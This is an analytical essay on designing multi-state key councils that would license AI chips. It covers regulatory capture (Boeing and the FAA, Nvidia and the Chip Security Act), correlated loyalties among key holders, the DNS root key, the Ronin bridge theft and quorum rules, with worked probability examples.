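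Suppose an inspector finds that a data centre has broken its limits, and that losing its licence would cost the owner $10 million a month. If the owner has to spend $1.25 to give the inspector a benefit worth $1, it could offer the inspector a benefit worth at most $8 million to stay silent if the licence lasts one month, or $96 million if it lasts a year. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the best response to capture is to reduce the industry's stake in each decision, which favours short licences. But an inspector who handles all twelve monthly renewals could still sell a year's silence, so the inspectors would have to rotate too.

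*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (edited by Carpenter and Moss, 2013) sets a standard for proving capture. Someone alleging it must say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could overturn. They must also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. People often allege capture on weaker grounds, when a policy they dislike happens to profit an industry.

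Material capture works through jobs, campaign money or threats to a regulator's budget. A regulator may also come to favour an industry because the industry supplies most of its information, or because its staff have come to see problems as the industry does. In Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak calls this change of outlook cultural capture and traces it to the ordinary habit of listening more readily to people one identifies with, looks up to or knows personally. A ban on gifts would not help with either problem. Dependence on industry information may also not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because it can arise without anyone intending it. But approving a dangerous licence does as much harm when a key holder relies on a company's honest mistake as when the holder hopes for a job there.

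### Ways into a key-holding body

| Route | How it works | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The chipmaker writes the code that the holders sign | Weak limits, or limits that suit its own products |
| Licence servers | The chipmaker carries requests and signatures between chips and holders | Delay or loss of a rival's licences |
| Risk evidence | Developers test their own models and report the results | Lax renewal |
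| Staff | Officials come from the industry and hope to return to it | Lax renewal and friendly readings of unclear rules |
| Funding | Licence fees or company grants pay the body's costs | Quick approvals, since refusals reduce its income |
| A seat | A company votes or attends meetings | Early notice of decisions, and rules that keep newcomers out |

A government that wanted to check firmware independently would need engineers who could read all of it and understand the chip it runs on. If a key holder lacked such engineers, its signature would show only that the chipmaker had requested it.

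Rules that shut out newcomers can look like strict safety rules. Suppose every licence for a large training run required $20 million of safety testing. That would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion run and 20% to the cost of a $100 million run. The testing might be worth the money, but an established developer could support it both to improve safety and to hinder smaller competitors, so the key holders can learn little from its support about whether the rule is sound.

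A higher quorum helps against a company that has captured one or two national agencies, but much less if every holder reads the same risk report or signs firmware from the same supplier. In a 5-of-7 system, a company could also stop a rival's chips by using a false accusation to persuade three holders to withhold their signatures. A server operator could have the same effect without persuading any holder, by quietly delaying the rival's requests.

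### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long delegated much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to it. Under a system it created in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the manufacturer selects and manages them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

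In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from the United States and nine other jurisdictions, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

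According to the September 2020 final report by the House transportation committee's majority staff, Boeing had learned from a simulator test that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation could lose the aircraft. Four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described two cases, one involving the 787, in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

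The overruled experts are the best evidence of capture, because the FAA had the information and its managers still chose Boeing's position. The silence about MCAS better fits dependence. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which it would not have needed to do if the agency had fully taken its side. Not every inquiry blamed delegation. An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was well controlled and should continue.

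Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020, with a law that gave the FAA a say over each new company representative and made it an offence for managers to interfere with these representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but Boeing could still punish representatives through their pay and their place in the order for layoffs. The FAA had meanwhile taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and returned part of this work to Boeing only in September 2025.

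If a chipmaker's engineers certified firmware for a key council, they would be in the same position as Boeing's representatives. Seven governments might sign, but they would be relying on the work of engineers whose promotions the chipmaker decided. The council could reduce this risk by choosing and paying the engineers itself and giving them a way to report problems without going through their managers.

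### Influence over AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine the management of information, seven the industry's high status, and seven its influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

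These interviews record what informed people believe, not how far any policy moved. The interviewees' answers suggest that bribery is the wrong thing to look for, because most of the channels they named work by shaping what officials know and think is important. For a key council, that would mean influencing the evidence on risk and the drafting of rules.

Reporting since then has mostly been about Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In December 2025, Huang met President Trump and, separately and behind closed doors, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). The following month, the Commerce Department issued rules for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Newsday described the rules as a sign of Huang's growing power and closeness to the president. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, complained in a 2026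 statement on its website that Huang had time for a private dinner with Republican senators but not for a public hearing.

Huang testified on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told senators Trump had telephoned twice during Huang's brief absence as head of Nvidia. Vice President Vance had offered to have officials give the company's board assurances about Huang's return.

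This access was unusual, but it did not necessarily change the H200 decision, because the president may have wanted the sales anyway.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is a useful test of these ideas because it shows how an industry responded to a proposed control on AI chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, after reports that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Huang had recently told reporters that there was "no evidence" of such smuggling (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*), but at the December 2026 hearing he said that it was happening.

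The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could detect diversion. The department could choose among methods that include inspections, company attestations and location signals. In one method, ping-based verification, a server measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles.

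The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a campaigner who disclaims any legal expertise, compares it with the original.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
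| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring those the department finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

Under the later text, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after the bill became law, if ever. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be periodic, because an owner who expects inspectors can move chips before they arrive.

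By July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the Act and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, a plan the Chinese embassy denounced (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan needed, and by 4 December congressional leaders expected to release the text within days (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law.

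### Kill switches and the industry's objections

An Act about chip location would not create licence keys. Its sponsors included a disclaimer, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes from an earlier text, that nothing in it requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But shortly before the bill appeared, Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, told Reuters that regulators should also stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

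Nvidia publicly opposes such controls altogether. In early August 2025, it stated that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Its full statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in control would give hackers a single point to attack and make foreign customers distrust American technology. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found flaws in the device.

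The argument is strongest against a secret control held by one government. It is weaker against a licence system based on a treaty, because owners would know about the system and a thief would need shares from several holders. But as with any off-switch, a blocking set of holders could still disable machines that hospitals and air-traffic systems depend on, and a flaw in the circuit that checks licences would affect every chip that contained it.

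The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, during technical talks, that they could of course do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request for comment. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence before an advanced chip could connect. This would bring American law much closer to the off-switches described above.

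On 30 November, three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that its records feed Commerce Department audits. The requirement was a large shift from the company's earlier resistance, and it means that the auditors will rely on a system the chipmaker built.

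### Whether the Act's history shows capture

The public interest here is fairly clear, since both parties want to keep restricted chips out of China. It is less clear that this bill serves that interest. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that location checks would produce useful leads at a feasible but significant cost, but that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. A legislator could therefore have wanted more time for testing without acting on Nvidia's behalf.

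Policy shifted towards the industry between the two texts, with deadlines lengthened and one duty made optional. The cause is much harder to establish. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence, and Congress may have accepted that the Commerce Department needed more time. The bill also kept advancing, which would be unexpected if the industry had captured Congress.

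Foster's account could be evidence of intent if Nvidia let its trade association call feasible measures infeasible. But Foster is a sponsor of the bill, the association speaks for many companies, and a measure can be feasible but untested. Nvidia had also publicly acknowledged that software for checking location was "technically feasible to develop", according to an earlier company statement quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

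The defeat of the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China, is a stronger candidate for capture. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove it from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it, according to Faisal. This shows the industry's intent, its action and an outcome it wanted. It does not show whether the bill served the public interest or whether the White House would have opposed it anyway. Carpenter and Moss also require a repeated pattern, and this is a single success.

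Lobbying a legislature differs from capturing the agency that applies its rules, and the Commerce Department would be the closer parallel to a key-holding body. Before Nvidia's CEO testified to the Senate Banking Committee, a Republican senator demanded the department's letters to Nvidia about diverted chips (Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). At the hearing, Senator Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The letters might help answer her question by showing whether officials missed the diversion or knew of it and did little.

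### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The best evidence for independent funding comes from Gujarat in India, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it cannot show how much the funding alone achieved. A key council could copy all of these changes by putting a levy on chip sales and assigning its own assessors to each large training run.

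The council would also have to ensure that its income did not depend on how quickly it made decisions. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and in return the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Expiring licences would put the council's reviewers under similar pressure at every renewal.

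Independent experts are harder to find, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. That reasoning applies even more to servers that carry licences. Rotating inspectors might also help. In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting some banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. It attributed the gap partly to the states' concern for local economies and partly to differences in resources, and found no sign that examiners were seeking jobs in the industry. For chip keys, this suggests that a country with a large AI industry should not be the only one to inspect its own data centres.

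Evidence is mixed on cooling-off periods, which bar officials for a year or more from joining companies they oversaw. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because winning hard cases advertised their skill. A long ban would also deter the engineers a key council most needs. A narrower rule could bar officials only from joining companies whose licences they had handled, with the council paying their salaries during the ban.

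Recusal, in which someone with a conflict of interest stands aside, may change fewer results than its supporters expect. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined votes by the outside experts who advise the FDA on drugs. Excluding members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority in any of them.

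In a key council, recusal would also make blocking easier. If one holder in a 5-of-7 system stands aside, five of the other six must sign, so blocking takes two refusals instead of three. Lowering the quorum to four would bring the number back to three, but four holders could then sign something forbidden. It would be simpler for each state to name a reserve official who could use its share when the usual official had a conflict.

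Companies with opposing interests can expose flaws in one another's claims. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that experts with ties only to the drug's maker voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with 52% for those without ties. Experts with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, backed the Gain AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. They stood to gain because the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Rivals are therefore useful witnesses on a question that divides them, such as whether a chipmaker's tracking tool works, but poor witnesses on a rule that would keep newcomers out of the market, because all of them might profit from it.

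## Correlated loyalties and the assumption that holders are independent

A quorum protects best against pressures that reach holders one at a time, and much less against a common shock. A common shock is one event or pressure that causes several holders to breach the agreement, either by signing or by refusing to sign. Holders are exposed to such shocks because allies vote together, a great power can threaten several governments at once, and one chipmaker may supply every holder's firmware.

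### What the cryptography proves

In Shamir's scheme, fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Threshold signatures give a slightly weaker guarantee because everyone can see the public key. Fewer than k holders learn nothing beyond what that key reveals.

Neither guarantee covers k holders who cooperate. Yakira and colleagues explain that the usual proofs assume that participants follow the rules unless an adversary has corrupted them, and that the adversary can corrupt fewer than half of them. They object that someone who controls all but one of the holders needed is unlikely to stop there, since one more would give them control of the whole system.

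Petrie describes the off-switch's quorum as "multiple independent parties". The mathematics works the same whether or not the parties are independent, so designers have to establish their independence by other means.

### How a small common shock changes the odds

Suppose nine governments hold keys, any five can sign, and each has a 10% chance of turning in a given year, independently of the others. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances. There are 126 possible groups of five, so the chance that exactly five holders turn is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine holders gives

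126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.0009,

or about one failure in 1,100 years.

Now suppose that each holder's risk is still 10%, but 1 percentage point of it comes from a shock that turns all nine, such as a military crisis in which a shared protector demands their signatures. In a year without the shock, each holder's risk q must satisfy 0.01 + 0.99q = 0.1, so q is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Putting q in place of 0.1 in the sum above, and 1 − q in place of 0.9, gives 0.00057. The total chance of failure is therefore

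0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00057 ≈ 0.0106,

which is about twelve times higher, or one failure in 95 years. An inspector who assessed the holders one by one would find the same 10% risk in both cases.

The table compares these results with a shock that reaches only three of the nine holders. Each holder's total risk is 10% throughout.

| Failure | Independent holders | 1% shock turns all nine | 1% shock turns three |
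|---|---|---|---|
| Five turn (enough to sign or block in a 5-of-9 system) | 0.09% | 1.06% | 0.19% |
| Seven turn (enough to sign in a 7-of-9 system) | 0.0003% | 1.00% | 0.0015% |
| Three turn (enough to block in a 7-of-9 system) | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.8% |

Correlation matters most for the rare failures that a high quorum is supposed to prevent. Raising the quorum from five to seven makes wrongful signing about 300 times less likely if the holders are independent, but makes almost no difference if a shock can turn all nine. Even a unanimous quorum would then leave a 1% risk. Separating the holders so that the shock reaches only three of them helps much more. Correlation hardly changes the risk of blocking in a 7-of-9 system, because three of nine holders will turn fairly often anyway.

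### The effective number of holders

The correlation between two holders, written ρ, is 0 if they turn independently and 1 if they always turn together. When n holders are independent, the variance of the fraction that turns is proportional to 1/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. It is then the same as for a smaller group of independent holders, whose size is called the effective number:

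n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine holders and a correlation of 0.25, the effective number of independent holders is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25), or 3. Adding more holders with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.25, or 4. In the example with a 1% shock to all nine holders, the correlation is about 0.09 and the effective number is 5.2.

The effective number measures variance, not the chance that a quorum turns. Consider two councils of nine, in which each holder again has a 10% chance of turning. The first has three independent alliances of three holders, and the members of each alliance always turn together. In the second, there is a 2.7% chance of a shock that turns everyone, and if there is no shock the holders turn independently. The average correlation between pairs of holders is 0.25 in both councils, so both have an effective number of 3.

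With a quorum of five, the two councils are about equally safe. The first has a 2.8% chance of failing, which happens if at least two alliances turn, and the second has a 2.7% chance. With a quorum of seven, the first council fails only if all three alliances turn, so its risk falls to 0.1%, while the second's stays at 2.7%. Designers who looked only at the effective number would miss this difference.

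### Listing who might act together

Designers can instead list the sets of holders that might act together, a list cryptographers call an adversary structure. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* defines it to include every subset of any set on the list, so designers need to write down only the sets that aren't contained in a larger one. A head count is the special case in which the list contains every set up to a certain size.

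Suppose nine holders, A to I, have a quorum of five, and the largest alliance is A, B, C and D. The system passes a check that counts only alliance members, because the alliance is one signature short. But E, though outside the alliance, keeps its signing equipment in a data centre that A's government controls. A, B, C, D and E should therefore be counted together, and they have enough signatures to meet the quorum.

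In 1997, Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer extended the standard results on secure joint computation to lists of the sets of holders who might be disloyal together. The standard results require n, the number of holders, to be greater than 3f, where f is the number of disloyal holders. With a list, the requirement is that no three of its sets together include every holder. Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter developed a similar idea for computers that store copies of the same data, and called the list a fail-prone system. In their version, any two quorums must share at least one loyal member whichever listed set fails, and there must always be a quorum with no member in that set.

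A list can also show that fewer holders are enough. Suppose that, among seven holders, A, B and C might act together, but D, E, F and G would each act only alone. Under a head count that allowed for any three disloyal holders, ten holders would be needed. But any three sets from the list cover at most five of the seven holders, so seven are enough with a suitable rule. For example, the system could accept signatures from D, E, F and G together, or from any six holders. If A, B and C refuse, the other four can sign, and if any one holder refuses, the other six can. Key shares can follow a rule like this. *Temporary Assumptions for Quantum Multiparty Secure Computations* notes that researchers have built secret sharing for arbitrary lists of authorised groups.

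A rule of this kind depends on the list being right. If D, E, F and G shared a supplier that could misuse their keys, the supplier could sign wrongfully with those four, whereas a 5-of-7 system would require five. Adding every imaginable coalition to the list would not help, because no rule could then pass. A list also does not show which sets of holders are likely to act together.

### The internet's root key

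The key at the root of the internet's domain name system shows how independent careful designers can make key holders, and the limits of that independence. Two facilities each have seven officers of their own, three of whom must take part to activate the key's hardware. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries. Only one officer is American, and no country has more than one officer at either facility.

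IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. It uses "binomial probability", which treats each person as independent, to put the chance of a colluding group below one in a million. The April 2025 edition keeps the same figure.

The officers alone do not provide that much protection. If each has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of the seven are is about 0.4%. But activating the hardware also takes a ceremony administrator, a witness and two safe controllers. Suppose one administrator and one witness are on duty, and either of two people can fill each safe controller's role. If everyone is independent, the chance of a dishonest group is

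0.0038 × 0.05² × 0.0975² ≈ 0.00000009,

or about one in 11 million. If a single pressure turned the administrator, the witness and both safe controllers together, again with a 5% chance, the result would rise to about one in 5,300. IANA requires the officers to be unaffiliated with the key's operator, but its practice statement sets no such rule for the other four.

The officers also have less physical control than one would expect from their number. According to the practice statement, their smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes inside the operator's facility, and each officer takes home only the key to a box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives every card the same published PIN, 11223344. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill the boxes open on camera if the officers can't attend and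 signatures are about to expire.

Both facilities are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California. In *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, Christopher Hawker (2025) called for moving one to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland, but pointed out that the operator's contract forbids this. A draft of ICANN's *Naming Function Agreement* (2016) likewise required all primary operations and systems to stay in the United States. (ICANN is the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system.)

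Seven other people, from six countries, hold recovery shares and keep them in places under their own control. But those shares only unlock encrypted backups that the operator holds, so the seven could not rebuild the key in another country without the operator. International holders therefore protect well against collusion among themselves, but much less well against an American order to the operator. The United States is not known to have given such an order, but the possibility of one is another reason for each state to host its own share of a chip key, in hardware that works without an operator's help.

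Two common shocks have already affected the root key, and neither involved disloyalty. In 2020 and 2021, the holders could not travel because of the pandemic, according to slides from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators. ICANN recounts that all attendance at ceremonies had to be remote for a time. If each officer had an independent 10% chance of missing a ceremony, five of the seven would be absent about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years at four ceremonies a year. The pandemic began in the system's tenth year. In 2023, the operator abandoned a newly generated key because the hardware that stored it had reached the end of its life.

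Each ceremony produces three months of signatures, which gives the operator time to deal with a shared disruption. Domain Incite reported that the last resort in one set of ICANN contingency plans was to stop signing the root altogether, at a high risk of widespread outages. If chip licences lasted only days, the key holders would have much less time to recover.

### The Ronin bridge

The Ronin bridge let players of the online game Axie Infinity move cryptocurrency between Ethereum and the game's own blockchain. Five of its nine validators had to approve each withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, thieves used five validators' keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. At October 2026 prices, this would be worth about $430 million. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation.

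Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators, one short of a quorum. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the thieves got the fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, so the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, let the company sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The thieves compromised one Sky Mavis employee, entered the company's systems, and used the old permission to get the Axie DAO's signature too. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw funds.

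Sky Mavis, the largest operator, held four keys and the quorum was five, so counting each operator's keys would not have revealed the danger. A list of who could sign for whom would have shown that Sky Mavis could reach five. If nine separate organisations had run the validators, each with a 10% chance of a break-in, the chance of thieves gaining a quorum would have been about 0.09%. With Sky Mavis able to reach five keys, it was about 10%. Withdrawing the old permission that let Sky Mavis sign with a fifth key would have cut the chance only to about 4%, because thieves who broke into Sky Mavis would still have needed just one more key.

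Ronin raised the threshold to eight of nine after the theft. Thieves with the same five keys would have needed three more, but any two validators could block a withdrawal. Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators' computers were falling behind the network.

Ronin blamed the theft on having too few validators. *Back to Building*, its later account, set a target of 21 validators within three months and more than 100 in the long run. More validators help only if more organisations control them. If one company ran 11 of the 21 and the quorum was 11, one compromised employee could again be enough for a theft. A chip agreement's record of who can operate each key should therefore include anyone with an old or emergency permission.

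### Estimating how closely states are aligned

The designers of a chip agreement would have to judge how holders might break it together before any of them had signed a licence. UN voting records are an obvious place to start, because they are public and cover almost every state. But raw agreement exaggerates how closely two states are linked, because many resolutions have broad support. If two states each vote yes 90% of the time and vote independently, they will still agree on 82% of votes (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead agree on 90% of votes, both vote yes 85% of the time, and the correlation between their votes is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.09, or about 0.44.

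Votes also don't show why states agree. The research on Security Council members suggests that aid and loans buy some of their support, so two governments may vote alike because they have the same donor. Their agreement could end if the donor stopped paying or a rival offered more.

Alliance treaties show which governments would lose protection if they defied an ally, but not whether they would comply. European governments opposed the United States over Iran in 2018, but Swift still suspended Iranian banks, so the governments' opinions alone would have been a poor guide to the outcome.

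Trade figures can show how much a holder depends on one buyer or seller, but totals may hide dependence on essential goods traded in small amounts. China's controls on a few rare earths stopped production at some car factories. For key holders, the most useful information may be which companies host their equipment, make their secure hardware and write their firmware.

A table can collect the holders' shared dependencies. In this invented example, seven holders, A to G, have a quorum of five, so any three can block.

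| Shared dependency | Holders exposed | Could they block? | Could they sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military protector | A, B, C, D | Yes | No |
| Host of signing equipment | C, D, E | Yes | No |
| Maker of secure hardware | A, B, C, E, F | Yes | Yes |
| Main export market | F, G | No | No |

If the host is in the protector's country, that country's government can pressure A, B, C, D and E, who are enough holders to sign. Each row, and each combination of rows that one actor controls, therefore gives a set for the adversary structure. The table shows how many holders a shock could reach, not how many would give way. The International Criminal Court's judges, for instance, kept their arrest warrant in force despite American sanctions.

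### Why past votes may mislead in a crisis

A voting record may not include the kind of shock that matters most. If a shock has a 1% chance of happening each year, a 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing none. In the example with nine holders and a quorum of five, someone relying on such a record would see holders turn independently about 9.1% of the time and would estimate the yearly chance of failure at 0.06%, when the true figure would be 1.06%, about 18 times as high.

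The record also leaves out votes that would have tested governments' loyalties but never took place, such as the one on invading Iraq. Most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government can often vote on principle with few consequences. At the shipping talks, some governments' votes in April 2025 would have been a poor guide to their votes in October, after the American threats.

A crisis can also divide states that usually agree. Allies that follow their protector on routine resolutions might refuse to license an AI project that could endanger them too. Past votes could then overstate the danger a bloc poses.

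Because the correlation between holders is so uncertain, designers would do better to test a range of shocks than to rely on one estimate. In the 5-of-9 example, if a shock to all nine holders has a yearly chance of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, the total risk of failure is about 0.19%, 1.06% and 5%, respectively. The shock causes more than half of the risk in each case, so removing a dependency that all nine share would help more than making each holder slightly more trustworthy.

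## Membership rules: who holds keys, for how long and in which groups

The choice of key holders largely determines which shocks an agreement must survive, because each state or institution has its own protectors, suppliers and funders. Some groups of holders resist coercion but tend to deadlock, while others reach decisions more readily but are easier to coerce.

### Who might hold the keys

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Congressman Foster wants allied democracies to hold the keys. Chips would renew their licences with an entity run by "the trusted democracies of the world", meaning the six or eight countries that control choke points in chipmaking, such as the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan. In his example, six countries have keys and any four can issue a licence. He would not rely on one state because a government may stop deserving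 trust, and Taiwan's might not survive an attack. He also thinks other democracies would not let an American president decide alone who may run AI chips.

Allies are less likely than rivals to deadlock, but they are more exposed to pressure from a protector they share. If the United States held one of the six keys, it would need three of the other five holders to force a signature and two to block one. If each had a 30% chance of giving way, independently of the others, the United States could force a signature 16% of the time and block one 47% of the time. Several of them depend on American troops, so they might well give way together, which would make a forced signature more likely. China would have no say, and would probably treat the licences as another export control.

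A council of rival great powers is much safer against wrongful signing, because each member has a motive to refuse to sign and to expose the others. The obvious danger is deadlock, but the rivals might also strike a deal at everyone else's expense, for instance by licensing each other's chips and refusing to license those of newcomers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar risk in hardware. If two blocs each supplied one of a pair of security processors that check each other, outside countries could trust the chips only if they trusted the blocs not to collude.

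Smaller states that share a seat are harder to coerce one at a time, because a great power has to sway enough of them to win the group's internal vote. But they may be cheap to buy, as the recruitment of small island states to the Whaling Commission suggests. The group also needs a way to sign without giving its share to a secretariat that someone could pressure. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes a suitable method, which treats each group's share of the secret as a secret in its own right and divides it among the group's members.

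Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies have enough leverage to negotiate a vote for themselves. A company would know the hardware and resist needless shutdowns, but it would profit from some of the licences it voted on. Its home government could also order it to sign or refuse, which would give that government a second vote. Scientists are harder to influence with offers of trade or aid to their governments, but they can be targeted with personal sanctions or offers of jobs or research money. An international body takes no instructions from any one state, but it depends on its members for its budget and on a host country for its premises.

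The choice of international body also determines which states it represents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could convene an oversight council for AI chips. China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, while the UN includes almost every state.

### Requiring signatures from every group

An agreement with several kinds of holder can use a compound quorum, which requires separate majorities within two or more groups. Suppose nine holders form three groups of three, and a licence needs two signatures from each group. The licence needs six signatures in total, as under a plain 6-of-9 rule, but only 27 of the 84 possible sets of six holders can sign it (three possible pairs in each group, or 3 × 3 × 3). If all six holders in two groups conspired, they would still need two signatures from the third group.

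The compound rule makes it easier to block a licence, because two refusals in any one group are enough, whereas a plain 6-of-9 rule takes four. But it protects better against a split between two conflicting updates. Under either rule, any two quorums share at least three holders. Any three disloyal holders can cause a split under the plain rule, while the compound rule requires at least one in each group.

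How much a compound quorum helps depends on how the groups match the holders' alliances. In the table, each holder has a 10% chance of turning in a given year, and the members of an alliance always turn together.

| How holders turn | 6-of-9: sign | 6-of-9: block | Two from each group: sign | Two from each group: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.006% | 0.8% | 0.002% | 8.2% |
| Three alliances, each forming one group | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
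| Three alliances, each with one member in every group | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

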